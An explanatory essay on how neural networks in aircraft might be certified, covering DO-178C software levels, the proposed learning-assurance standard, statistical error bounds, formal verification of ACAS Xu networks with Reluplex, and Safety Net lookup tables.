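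On an embedded processor, the largest difference was 0.0000007, well within that margin. On an ordinary server, a 16-bit floating-point version differed by up to 0.003 and also passed, while a version using 12-bit integers differed by 0.02 and failed. A second network, which calculates loads on the aircraft, also passed on the embedded processor.

Both networks produce numbers from a few measurements, and neither handles images. A runway detector also makes yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny rounding difference can reverse a decision if the score is close to the threshold. Valot and colleagues proposed measuring how much accuracy a detector could lose this way, but did not test the method on a detector. They compared outputs only on test samples, which they acknowledge may not be enough to verify the implementation.

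Image networks may also need special chips and compilers that convert the networks into instructions for those chips. Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025), in *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, found that TVM, an existing compiler, transforms a network in so many ways that engineers would have trouble tracing the result. They wrote a simpler compiler that produces an output for inspection after each step, and used it to run a small image network on simulators of the chip. Much work remains before a large runway network could be compiled this way, but DO-178C already deals with this kind of problem. If the work succeeded, the airplane would carry a faithful copy of the trained network, which would repeat any mistakes the network makes in snow.

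### Deterministic but still opaque

Discussions of whether networks can be certified often treat four different properties as one:

| Property | Meaning | Does the frozen runway network have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-deterministic | The same input can give different outputs | No, if the order of the arithmetic is fixed |
| Adaptive | The weights keep changing in service | No |
| Opaque | People cannot read the reasons for an answer from the weights | Yes |
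| Statistical | Its behaviour comes from patterns in examples, and its accuracy on new inputs is known only as an estimated rate | Yes |

Engineers can remove non-determinism. The developers of the Level C runway detector, for instance, ran their training software in a mode that makes its results repeatable. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". They add that the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and that it will at first approve only the learned kind. NASA (2024) also concentrated on fixed networks when it collected the kinds of evidence that certification might need.

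Fixing the weights means that the network in the airplane is the one the developers tested, and repeatability makes a failure easier to investigate. But a deterministic driving network would still steer towards the guardrail every time it received the darker image. Its developers would still be unable to trace its weights to requirements, running it on one image would still execute all of its code, and the developers would still have needed examples to define the correct answer.

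### The case for using existing standards at Level D

Developers of Level D software need neither low-level requirements nor code coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues based their 2022 paper's argument on this.

Dmitriev and colleagues proposed training the network before software development begins, then giving it to the programmers as their low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, already allows a design model made of diagrams to serve as low-level requirements. The high-level requirements remain in ordinary language, and testers check the finished program against them. Nobody can trace the weights to those requirements, but Level D does not require this tracing. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a network that is fixed before service can meet every applicable objective.

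This fits the severity of the failures. A company that can recreate service conditions and recognise wrong answers can run the 3,000-hour test for a minor failure condition, so it needs less evidence from the design.

The FAA has accepted the approach in at least one case, agreeing with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for the cruising-altitude network. The network is Level D because it only makes recommendations to a pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, say that being only one component of the software did not reduce the assurance required of the network.

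### Two networks that read runway signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) extended the argument to Level C in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their system uses a camera to find and read the signs beside runways and taxiways. If it only gives pilots information, it can be Level D. The version they built could alert the crew or brake automatically when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, so they assigned it Level C. A future version for fully autonomous taxiing would be Level A or B.

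Level C, unlike Level D, calls for low-level requirements and statement coverage, so Dmitriev and colleagues used two networks and a monitor. One developer used MATLAB to build YOLOv2, which looks for signs in a single pass. Another used Python to build Faster R-CNN, which first proposes places where a sign might be and then examines them. The team trained the networks on images from two different flight simulators. They argued that because each network serves as a check on the other, each could be Level D while the whole system was Level C.

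The monitor passes on a result only if both networks read the same sign in roughly the same place. Each network draws a box around the sign. The monitor divides the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, and blocks the result if this ratio is below 0.32. Two boxes of equal size can meet that limit with slightly less than half of each box overlapping the other. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not derive it from an estimate of how much disagreement is dangerous.

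They also tagged each image with the conditions it showed and linked the tags to written requirements for the data. This restores some traceability, because a reviewer can check whether a required condition, such as snow, is missing. One of their tables lists 552 images by time of day and 48 images in snow. Even if a network had read all the signs correctly in 48 unseen snow images, its error rate in snow could be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

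The study examined 23 objectives that Level C adds or that come from DO-331. Dmitriev and colleagues report that they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network instead of the final program, and justified five by the architecture. Their detailed table lists only four justified by the architecture: identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, covering those requirements with tests, and covering the code's statements. The fifth concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control. According to the table, ordinary methods would work for it, but the study did not apply them.

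So the architecture substitutes for evidence where the premises about traceability and coverage fail, but it can do this only if the two networks seldom make the same mistake. Dmitriev and colleagues took sensible steps to separate the networks, but both sets of images follow the same requirements. They cover the same three airports, and every sign is between 10 and 16 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 20 knots covers 16 metres in about a second and a half. A condition that the requirements leave out is likely to be missing from both sets, and if both networks then misread a sign in the same way, the monitor will detect no disagreement.

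The paper reports perfect average precision for the Faster R-CNN network on its simulated test images, but it omits an important measurement, which is how often both networks were wrong together. A company could measure this at Level C, where about 300,000 hours of realistic operation without a joint failure would be enough, so the study's plan for certification is plausible.

Regulators may also not accept the lower level for each network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a network is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to persuade EASA that having two separate networks and a monitor justifies it.

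The route gets harder as failures become more serious. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace and found a cluster of computer-vision applications that were both complex and critical, the kind that most needs evidence from the design. In a study for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined a hypothetical Level A network that would use camera images to help keep an airplane on the runway's centre line after touchdown. They started from the view that existing standards may not be adequate for such a system, and built a separate safety argument for it rather than relying on DO-178C alone.

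## Learning assurance, the proposed standard of evidence for machine learning

Regulators and industry are drafting a common standard of evidence, called learning assurance, for networks less critical than the Level A one that Paul and colleagues examined. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA defines it as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The network must also meet its requirements and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". The definition closely follows that of development assurance for ordinary systems, but the generalisation and robustness requirement is new. It has to make up for evidence that reviewers would normally get by reading the design.

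Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V that runs down from the requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, developers collect data, train the network and verify it on the computers they trained it on. In the second, they build it into the airplane's equipment and verify it again, mostly under DO-178C.

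| Step | Evidence | Part of the software argument it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational design domain and performance requirements | Where the network must work, and how often it may be wrong | Requirements that define correct behaviour |
| Set data requirements, then collect and label the data | Examples that cover the domain and carry correct answers | Detailed requirements, and coverage of the code |
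| Separate the training and test data | Test results on examples the network has not seen | Tests written independently of the code |
| Train the network | A record of how each version came about | Traceability from code to requirements |
| Verify the trained network | Error rates on new inputs, and the effect of small changes to inputs | Inference between tested points |
| Implement it and verify it on the target hardware | A comparison of the installed network with the trained one | None, because ordinary software evidence still works here |

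EASA and Daedalean, the company behind the visual landing system, developed the W in a joint report published in March 2020. According to Daedalean, its study with the FAA led to a 140-page report in 2022 on landing guidance for light aircraft. The strength of the evidence that the network works on unfamiliar runways depends more on how many of those runways are tested than on the number of images. If a network recognised all ten new runways in a test, its failure rate on others could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

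### Where the network has to work

The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. For a runway detector, it might include approaches to paved runways by day or night, from five kilometres out, with no snow on the ground. Excluding snow makes the network easier to train and test, but the airplane then needs some way to keep the crew from relying on the detector when there is snow.

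*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that Airbus Helicopters trained to estimate a helicopter's weight at takeoff. A helicopter has no sensor for its own weight, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, and use a conservative total. The network instead uses 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, and receives 25 readings of each, taken twice a second. The domain is a permitted range for every parameter, and the developers can narrow a range where they have too little data or the network performs badly. Written rules mark the estimate invalid if a reading falls outside the domain.

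Setting a range for each input does not exclude unusual combinations. A helicopter's speed, altitude and engine power could each be ordinary but never occur together in the data. The design includes a second model to detect such cases, but that model learns without labelled answers, and the draft industry standard does not yet cover this method.

### From a safety target to an error rate

Developers must also state how often the network may be wrong, and they should derive that figure from the safety assessment. DO-178C has no method for this because it assigns software a level instead of a failure rate. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require both a level and a failure rate for networks, and proposes a way to derive the rate.

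A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, but it still has a failure probability because the images vary. Pai defines this as the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x with a wrong answer.

Pai's example, adapted from a design by Dmitriev and colleagues, is a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an airplane taxis. A failure of the warning is classed as minor, so its probability may be at most 10⁻³ per flight hour. The safety analysis allots missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An airplane passes two such signs on an average flight, so the probability of missing each one may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 5,000.

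The network can be much less reliable than that on a single image. The system examines 12 images in a row and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so it fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each miss has probability p and the misses are independent, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result is 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai rounds down and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which gives a chance of failure of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

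The weak point is the assumption that the network's misses on the 12 images are independent. Pai assumes a taxiing speed of 30 knots, a sign that the system must detect within 85 metres, a pilot who takes three seconds to react, and brakes that slow the airplane by 6 metres per second every second. The airplane covers 46 metres during the reaction and 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images. They will look nearly the same. In the extreme case, the network gives the same answer for all 12, and a miss rate of 0.1 per image becomes 0.1 per sign, 500 times the target.

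The error can also go the other way. A network that always missed the five most distant images of each sign but read the other seven would detect every sign despite missing 42% of images.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and uses the formula only to set the requirements. To verify them, developers must use realistic sequences of images and also check the target for whole signs. By the failure-free formula, checking that target takes about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign without a failure. The figure of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable training goal, but meeting it does not show that the system meets its safety target. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

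### Complete and representative data

Data requirements describe the examples that developers need, including which conditions the examples must show, where the data must come from and how accurate the labels must be. A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain, including rare ones. It is representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they will in service.

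These two aims can conflict. Suppose a runway detector's domain includes snow, and 2% of approaches in service are in snow. A representative set of 10,000 independent photographs would have 200 with snow. If the network got all 200 right, its error rate in snow could still be as high as 1.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the developers would need about 3,000 snow photographs, which would make up almost a quarter of the set.

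They can collect the extra photographs and correct for them afterwards. If the network is wrong on 0.1% of clear images and 5% of snow images, its error rate in service is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%.

Simply counting errors in the enlarged set would give an error rate of about 1.2%. The correction works only if the developers know how common snow is and have tagged each photograph correctly.

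Completeness gets harder to achieve as the number of conditions grows. If engineers divided each of the weight estimator's 14 parameters into low, medium and high, they would get 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations, before considering how the readings change over time. The estimator's test set has 2,110 samples. Many of the combinations cannot occur in flight, but the engineers have to work out which, and decide how finely to divide each parameter.

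Measuring the completeness of the data is the nearest equivalent to structural coverage, but it can reveal only missing data for conditions that someone has already listed. If the list omits snow, the data can be complete by every measure and still contain no snow.

### Keeping the test data unseen

Besides the training and test sets, developers normally set aside a validation set to compare versions of the network. Learning assurance requires the test data to be independent of the other two sets.

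A random split of video frames could put neighbouring frames from one approach in both the training and test sets, and a network that had memorised the approach would then pass. Splitting by approach is better, and splitting by airport is better still if the network must handle airports it has never seen, because the test airports are then absent from the training data.

Developers can also make a test set unreliable by reusing it too often. Suppose they train 100 versions of a network, each with a true error rate of 1%, and test them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions err independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one makes three errors or fewer. The developers would choose that version and report an error rate of 0.3% or less, although it is no better than the others. A fresh test set would probably reveal this.

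### What a record of the training can show

Developers can trace a network to the data and training run that produced it, although they can't trace individual weights to requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's aim as a documented path from the raw data through preparation and training to the model in the aircraft. If the runway detector starts to confuse car parks with runways, an investigator can check how many of the training airports had a car park next to the runway. Unlike tracing ordinary code, this helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

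EASA also wants engineers to have explanations of the network's behaviour, such as heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the answer. If these do not give full insight into the network, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk.

The training software needs qualification only if the applicant claims that the training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and focus on the frozen network. Compilers are treated similarly, in that testers check their output directly.

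### How far a test result carries

A network generalises if it meets its requirements on inputs from its domain that the developers did not use. EASA wants applicants to support a claim that a network generalises with quantified generalisation bounds, which put an upper limit on the difference between the measured error rate and the true one.

Pai calculates such a bound for the sign detector with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent images, the chance δ that the true miss rate differs from the measured one by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The number of images needed is therefore

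n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²).

The network must miss the sign in at most 10% of the test images, and the system can tolerate a true rate of 12.4%. Pai sets ε to half the difference, 0.012, and δ to 0.001, which gives

n ≥ 7.60 ÷ 0.000288 ≈ 26,393 images.

A company could collect 26,393 images. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of images. Pai's alternative, the normal approximation, would require only about 6,800. Both figures assume that the images are independent and representative, so 26,393 frames from a few hundred taxi runs would not be enough.

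This bound applies to a network that the developers fixed before they looked at the test data. It does not work on the training data, because training chose the weights to suit those images. A bound on training data has to hold for every network that the training could have produced. The usual way to get one is to add up the chance of a misleading result for each possible network. With N possible networks, the requirement becomes

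n ≥ (ln N + ln(2 ÷ δ)) ÷ (2ε²).

A network with ten million weights of 32 bits each has 2^320,000,000 possible settings, so ln N is about 222 million. For the same ε and δ, the developers would need about 770 billion independent training images. With 90,000 images, the upper bound on the true error rate is 3,500 percentage points above the rate on the training images, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

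The bound is so loose because the possible networks include ones that memorise every training image and fail on everything else. Training usually produces a much better network, but the formula doesn't account for this. Researchers can tighten such bounds by using more information about the network or its training, and EASA has funded research on the problem in a project called MLEAP. For a large image network, though, the most useful bound at present probably comes from a separate test set, and it assumes that the test images resemble those in service.

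Developers also have to check robustness, which is the ability to keep meeting the requirements when inputs are noisy, slightly altered or abnormal. Pai suggests including abnormal inputs in the operational design domain, so that failures on them count in the same error rate. The test set would then need enough images with dirty lenses, glare and half-hidden signs to measure how often these conditions cause a miss.

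### The helicopter weight estimator

Valot and colleagues followed the W-shaped process from the requirements to implementation on two aircraft processors. They assumed that a safety assessment would assign the helicopter weight estimator Level C. The performance requirements are statistical because nobody can write down the correct weight for every set of readings. The average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight, and the estimates must account for more than 80% of the variation in weight between takeoffs.

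On the 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% and the estimates accounted for 84.9% of the variation. To judge how these figures might change with other samples, Valot and colleagues drew 10,000 new sets at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the results for each. With 99% confidence, the average error was below 2% and the estimates accounted for more than 82.8% of the variation. They also calculated that they needed at least 1,811 samples to estimate the average error to within 5% of its value.

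This is good evidence about typical takeoffs like those in the data. But redrawing the same samples cannot reveal conditions missing from them, and an average can hide large errors. For a 10,000-kilogram helicopter, an average error of 1.9% is 190 kilograms, which could mean that 99 estimates in 100 were wrong by 170 kilograms and the last by 2,170. A pilot who used that last estimate to judge whether the helicopter could climb over a ridge would not be protected by the smaller errors in the other 99. Their 2025 paper on such a network also limited the network's largest error. Safety assessors would have to decide which errors are dangerous and how often each may occur, as Pai did for missed signs.

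The other requirements mainly concern arithmetic. *Stability* means that changing every input by the smallest step the computer can represent changes the output by less than 0.001. Valot and colleagues wrote this requirement for all inputs but checked it on samples. *Robustness* is narrower here than in EASA's guidance and requires only that no intermediate result exceeds its permitted range. Some of these results had no upper limit in the original design, so the team changed the network to cap them and then proved mathematically that they stay within range. The proof rules out an overflow like the one in the Boeing 787's counter, but it does not rule out an incorrect weight in the network.

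The installed network had to give exactly the same output as the trained one. The team tested nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight matched on every test sample. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which changed the rounding. With that instruction switched off, the same processor and compiler also matched exactly. An exact match meant the developers could apply the trained network's test results to the installed one.

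The evidence is therefore strongest at the end of the W-shaped process, where the developers have to show that two programs do the same arithmetic. It is weaker at the start, where they have to show that 14 ranges and 2,110 takeoffs represent what the helicopter will encounter.

### Where the rules stand

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly drafting the industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the August 2025 draft covered only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to Level C. It left out information security and human factors. A first vote at SAE had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports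 with supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

The new standard would leave DO-178C unchanged and add a layer above it. Before software development under DO-178C begins, developers would have to ensure that the planned hardware and software can preserve the trained network's performance. They would check this again after integration, because testing a single software or hardware item cannot show that the whole system preserves that performance.

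EASA has written the most detailed guidance of any regulator so far. It sorts AI applications into three levels by the role they leave to people; these are unrelated to software Levels A to E. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 acts under a person's oversight, and Level 3 works with little or no human intervention. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as a usable set of objectives but not definitive guidance. Proposed Issue 3 was published on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge).

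Binding European rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by publishing NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with general specifications for trustworthy AI. A second notice is to apply these specifications to the rules for particular fields of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the second notice would appear in 2026, but EASA did not include it in a list of recent work presented in September 2026.

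Until the rules are ready, EASA handles applications case by case. At first, it will accept only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, with no Level A or B items. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that Daedalean expected approval of its first cockpit product, a camera system that detects other aircraft, by early 2025. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that they expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year.

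The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. Its August 2024 roadmap contains principles but no detailed certification rules (FAA, 2024). The FAA wants to use existing regulations where it can, begin with less critical functions and settle new questions in an issue paper for each project. However, its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". More recent US government publications include Paul and colleagues' study and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which evaluates verification methods. Both are research reports, and neither is an accepted means of compliance.

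In practice, the two authorities have looked for similar evidence. Collins Aerospace gave the FAA a description of its cruising-altitude network's design, operational design domain, training data and training process, along with test results. These correspond to the main steps of the first V.

### Process evidence and the deployed network

The FAA's main concern about the draft standard is that it emphasises the development process over the network installed in the aircraft. A company could document its data sources, check its labels and keep its test set separate, yet still install a network that behaves dangerously in a condition its plans did not cover.

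The FAA has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence:

- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- how the network behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- its expected error on new inputs
- the statistical confidence in its results
- how much the output changes when an input changes
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

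Only the last is about the data. The others can all expose a bad network, whatever process produced it.

The objection is right that a perfect record of how developers collected 90,000 photographs does not show that the network can find a runway. But the W also requires tests of the trained network and the installed one, and Valot and colleagues' results address several of the FAA's six characteristics. The harder problem is that the process and the tests can share a mistake, because developers use the same operational design domain to choose the training data, the test data and the limits for rejecting inputs. If they forget that low sun can blind the camera, all three will have the same gap. Flights by people who did not choose the data would have a better chance of finding it.

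SAE International and EUROCAE answer that the standard is used as part of the ordinary system safety assessment. Applicants must still identify and classify the hazards, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment assigns a level higher than Level C. The objectives are stricter when a failure would have more severe effects, and the ban on learning in service removes another source of uncertainty.

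This reply deals well with the severity of a failure, provided that the classification is right, but it does not show that failures are rare enough. Even if none of the 2,110 test takeoffs had a dangerously wrong weight estimate, the rate of such errors could still be 0.14% per takeoff. If the helicopter takes off once an hour, that is about 140 times the limit for a major failure condition. The applicant would need far more test data, or another part of the system that catches nearly all the bad estimates before anyone uses them.

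SAE International and EUROCAE also say that a deployed model is ordinary software, "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. Under Pai's requirements, a network can miss a sign in one image out of ten and still be correct. The safety of that miss rate depends on how the misses cluster, which the developers can learn only by testing complete encounters.

It is therefore sensible to cap the first edition at Level C. At Levels A and B, testing alone cannot show that the failure limits are met, and good data records cannot make up for that. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on any initial guidance for those levels.

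## Proving a network's outputs and guarding them in flight

To certify a network at Level A or B, an applicant would need evidence that does not depend on a sample of inputs. Engineers can prove that some small networks give an acceptable answer for every input within a given range. For other networks, they can accept occasional wrong answers and install a simpler system that catches them in flight.

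### Collision-avoidance tables too big to carry

Much of the research on proving a network's outputs uses ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems designed to succeed TCAS, which large airliners carry today. Its designers built a mathematical model of encounters between two aircraft. For each combination of positions, headings and speeds, a computer scored every advisory the system could give, such as a left turn. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and issues the advisory with the best score.

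The table is too large for the computers that airplanes carry. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the original results at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers shrank the table for horizontal manoeuvres about 180-fold, but it still takes up more than 2 GB, and one current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

A network can hold an approximation of the table in far less space. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype for unmanned aircraft whose 45 networks took up less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical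 separation.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that networks alone do not preserve the collision-avoidance system's table exactly, and that a wrong entry could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues did not think this was enough for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and an error could lie between any two tested encounters.

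### Checking every input in a region

Katz and colleagues wrote a solver called Reluplex that searches a given range of inputs for one on which a network breaks a stated rule. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for every input in that range, including those nobody tested.

An invented network with one input shows how this is possible. It takes the distance *d* to another aircraft, in kilometres, and calculates

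score = 10 − 2 × max(0, d − 1) − 3 × max(0, d − 4).

The network gives an alert if its score is positive. Each "max" is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that replaces a negative total with zero. The rule to prove is that the network gives an alert at every distance from 0 to 4 kilometres.

Within that range, d − 4 is never positive, so the second neuron always gives zero and the solver can drop it. The first neuron leaves two cases. Up to 1 kilometre it also gives zero, and the score is 10. From 1 to 4 kilometres the score is 10 − 2(d − 1), which falls in a straight line from 10 to 4. The score is positive in both cases, which proves the rule. If the rule had covered distances up to 5 kilometres, the solver would have found a counterexample, such as 4.9 kilometres, where the score is −0.5.

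The computation grows with the number of neurons, because each one can be on or off and may double the number of cases to check. Each prototype network has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

In practice, Reluplex avoids checking most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear equations and inequalities. The solver temporarily lets a neuron's output be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after five repairs have failed to make the two consistent. As the solver narrows the range of each value, it can also rule out one case for many neurons, as happened with the second neuron above. Often, it had to split only about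 10% of the neurons to resolve the rest.

Katz and colleagues tried ten rules on the prototype networks. The table gives seven of them, including two about an aircraft directly ahead:

| Situation | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out on 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
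| The other aircraft is directly ahead (two rules) | The network never advises "clear of conflict" | Both proved for all 42 networks checked |
| The other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | The network advises a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Vertical separation is large | The network never advises a strong turn | Time ran out on the 1 network checked |
| Vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | The network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network checked |

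These results are far stronger than any test of the same rules could give. They were also slow to produce, as the 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total for networks with 300 neurons each.

Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 failures in the second row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away. Their decision may be right, but an applicant who drops a rule after seeing the network break it is like one who sets the pass mark after a flight test, and would have to justify the change to the authority.

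The proofs also depend on the solver's arithmetic. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. It checks the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee its results. A developer who wanted to replace tests with these proofs would probably need to qualify the solver or check its results by other means.

### Rules that nobody can write for a photograph

Researchers have since developed faster methods and applied them to more kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. But Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues compared methods for collision-avoidance networks in 2023 and found that no tool could both settle every case and handle large networks, according to Christensen and colleagues.

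Verifying a runway detector would be difficult even with an unlimited solver, because nobody can define "every image that contains a runway" as a region of inputs in which a rule should hold. Engineers can define such a region for "the other aircraft is directly ahead", which translates into a range of angles.

Engineers can instead prove that small changes to a particular image will not change the network's answer. Suppose the invented single-layer detector has a million weights whose absolute values add up to 1,000. If an image scores 8, changing each pixel by less than 0.008, or about two brightness steps out of 256, cannot reduce the score to zero. The proof covers more variations of the image than anyone could test, but it does not cover snow, which changes many pixels by a hundred steps or more, or any other image.

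### Storing every known error

Proving a few rules also leaves most of a collision-avoidance table unchecked. A network that never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is directly ahead might still advise a turn in the wrong direction. In 2021, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed a design, now called a Safety Net, that makes the whole system agree with the table.

The developers train a network on the table and compare its answers with the table's. They put every entry that the network gets wrong into a smaller lookup table. In flight, the system uses the lookup table's answer if the situation is listed there, and the network's answer otherwise.

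Contrary to usual practice in machine learning, the developers train and test the network on the same data, because the task is to compress a complete set of answers and there are no unseen entries to predict. They want the network to memorise the data, although memorisation would invalidate a test of a runway detector. If the network is less accurate, the lookup table grows to hold the extra errors, so the system's accuracy doesn't fall.

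Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, built Safety Nets for simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X. The horizontal system uses 40 networks and the vertical one uses nine. The best results came from networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons each, which got at least 97% of the entries right. The final systems compare as follows, in MiB (about a million bytes):

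| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the original table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Errors stored in the lookup table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) or more that ACAS X would need. Measured against 4 GiB, the horizontal system is about 860 times smaller and the vertical system about 18 times smaller.

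But 4 GiB is the size of a much larger system than the ones that were compressed. The simplified tables have so few entries that a plain list of the correct advisories, at one byte each, would take up only about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Each Safety Net is larger than the corresponding list. A more compact lookup table would shrink the vertical Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the horizontal networks alone are larger than the horizontal list.

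The study therefore gives better evidence that the method produces correct answers than that it saves memory. Christensen and colleagues warn that the sizes they report do not predict the size of a production system. They estimate that each part of their divided table would have about 1.2 billion entries under the full horizontal specification. If a network still got 0.35% of those wrong, one part would have about 4.2 million errors, and storing them in the study's current format would take roughly 900 MB.

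### Agreement with the table

Christensen and colleagues checked every entry, so their Safety Nets agree with the table at every point on its grid. Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, so the system rounds each live situation to the nearest one before passing it to the network. The network therefore receives only inputs that the developers have checked.

The uncertainty comes from rounding to the nearest grid point. The grid's bearings are 9 degrees apart, and its distances are 8,000 feet apart at the far end. Suppose another aircraft is 43,000 feet away at a bearing of 5 degrees, which puts it about 3,700 feet to one side of the airplane's course. The nearest grid point is 40,000 feet away at 9 degrees, or about 6,300 feet to the side. The Safety Net will give the table's answer for that grid point. The original systems instead blended the scores of neighbouring points, so they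 might give a different advisory.

Damour and colleagues had proved agreement over continuous regions. They divided the input space into 304,000 boxes, each spanning a range of values for every input, and used verification tools to check whether all the advisories the network could give within a box were consistent with the table. If the tools could not confirm this, the developers stored the table's answer for that box. This method covers the space between grid points, but they applied it only to fixed speeds and a single value of the time remaining. Christensen and colleagues covered all the time values in both simplified systems but left continuous regions to future work.

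Neither method shows that the table gives good advice. The simplified horizontal table assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. A Safety Net can reproduce every entry and still give bad advice to an aircraft flying at 400 knots. It could also give bad advice if the designers had assumed that pilots respond faster than they do. An applicant would have to validate the table separately, as with the requirements for any other software.

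Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets satisfy several EASA objectives, including the one on generalisation bounds, because the difference between the measured and true error rates is zero across the grid. The argument is sound for a function with a complete table of trusted answers, but it doesn't apply to a runway detector. With a million pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, too many for any table to cover even if the correct answers were known.

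### A monitor, a switch and a backup

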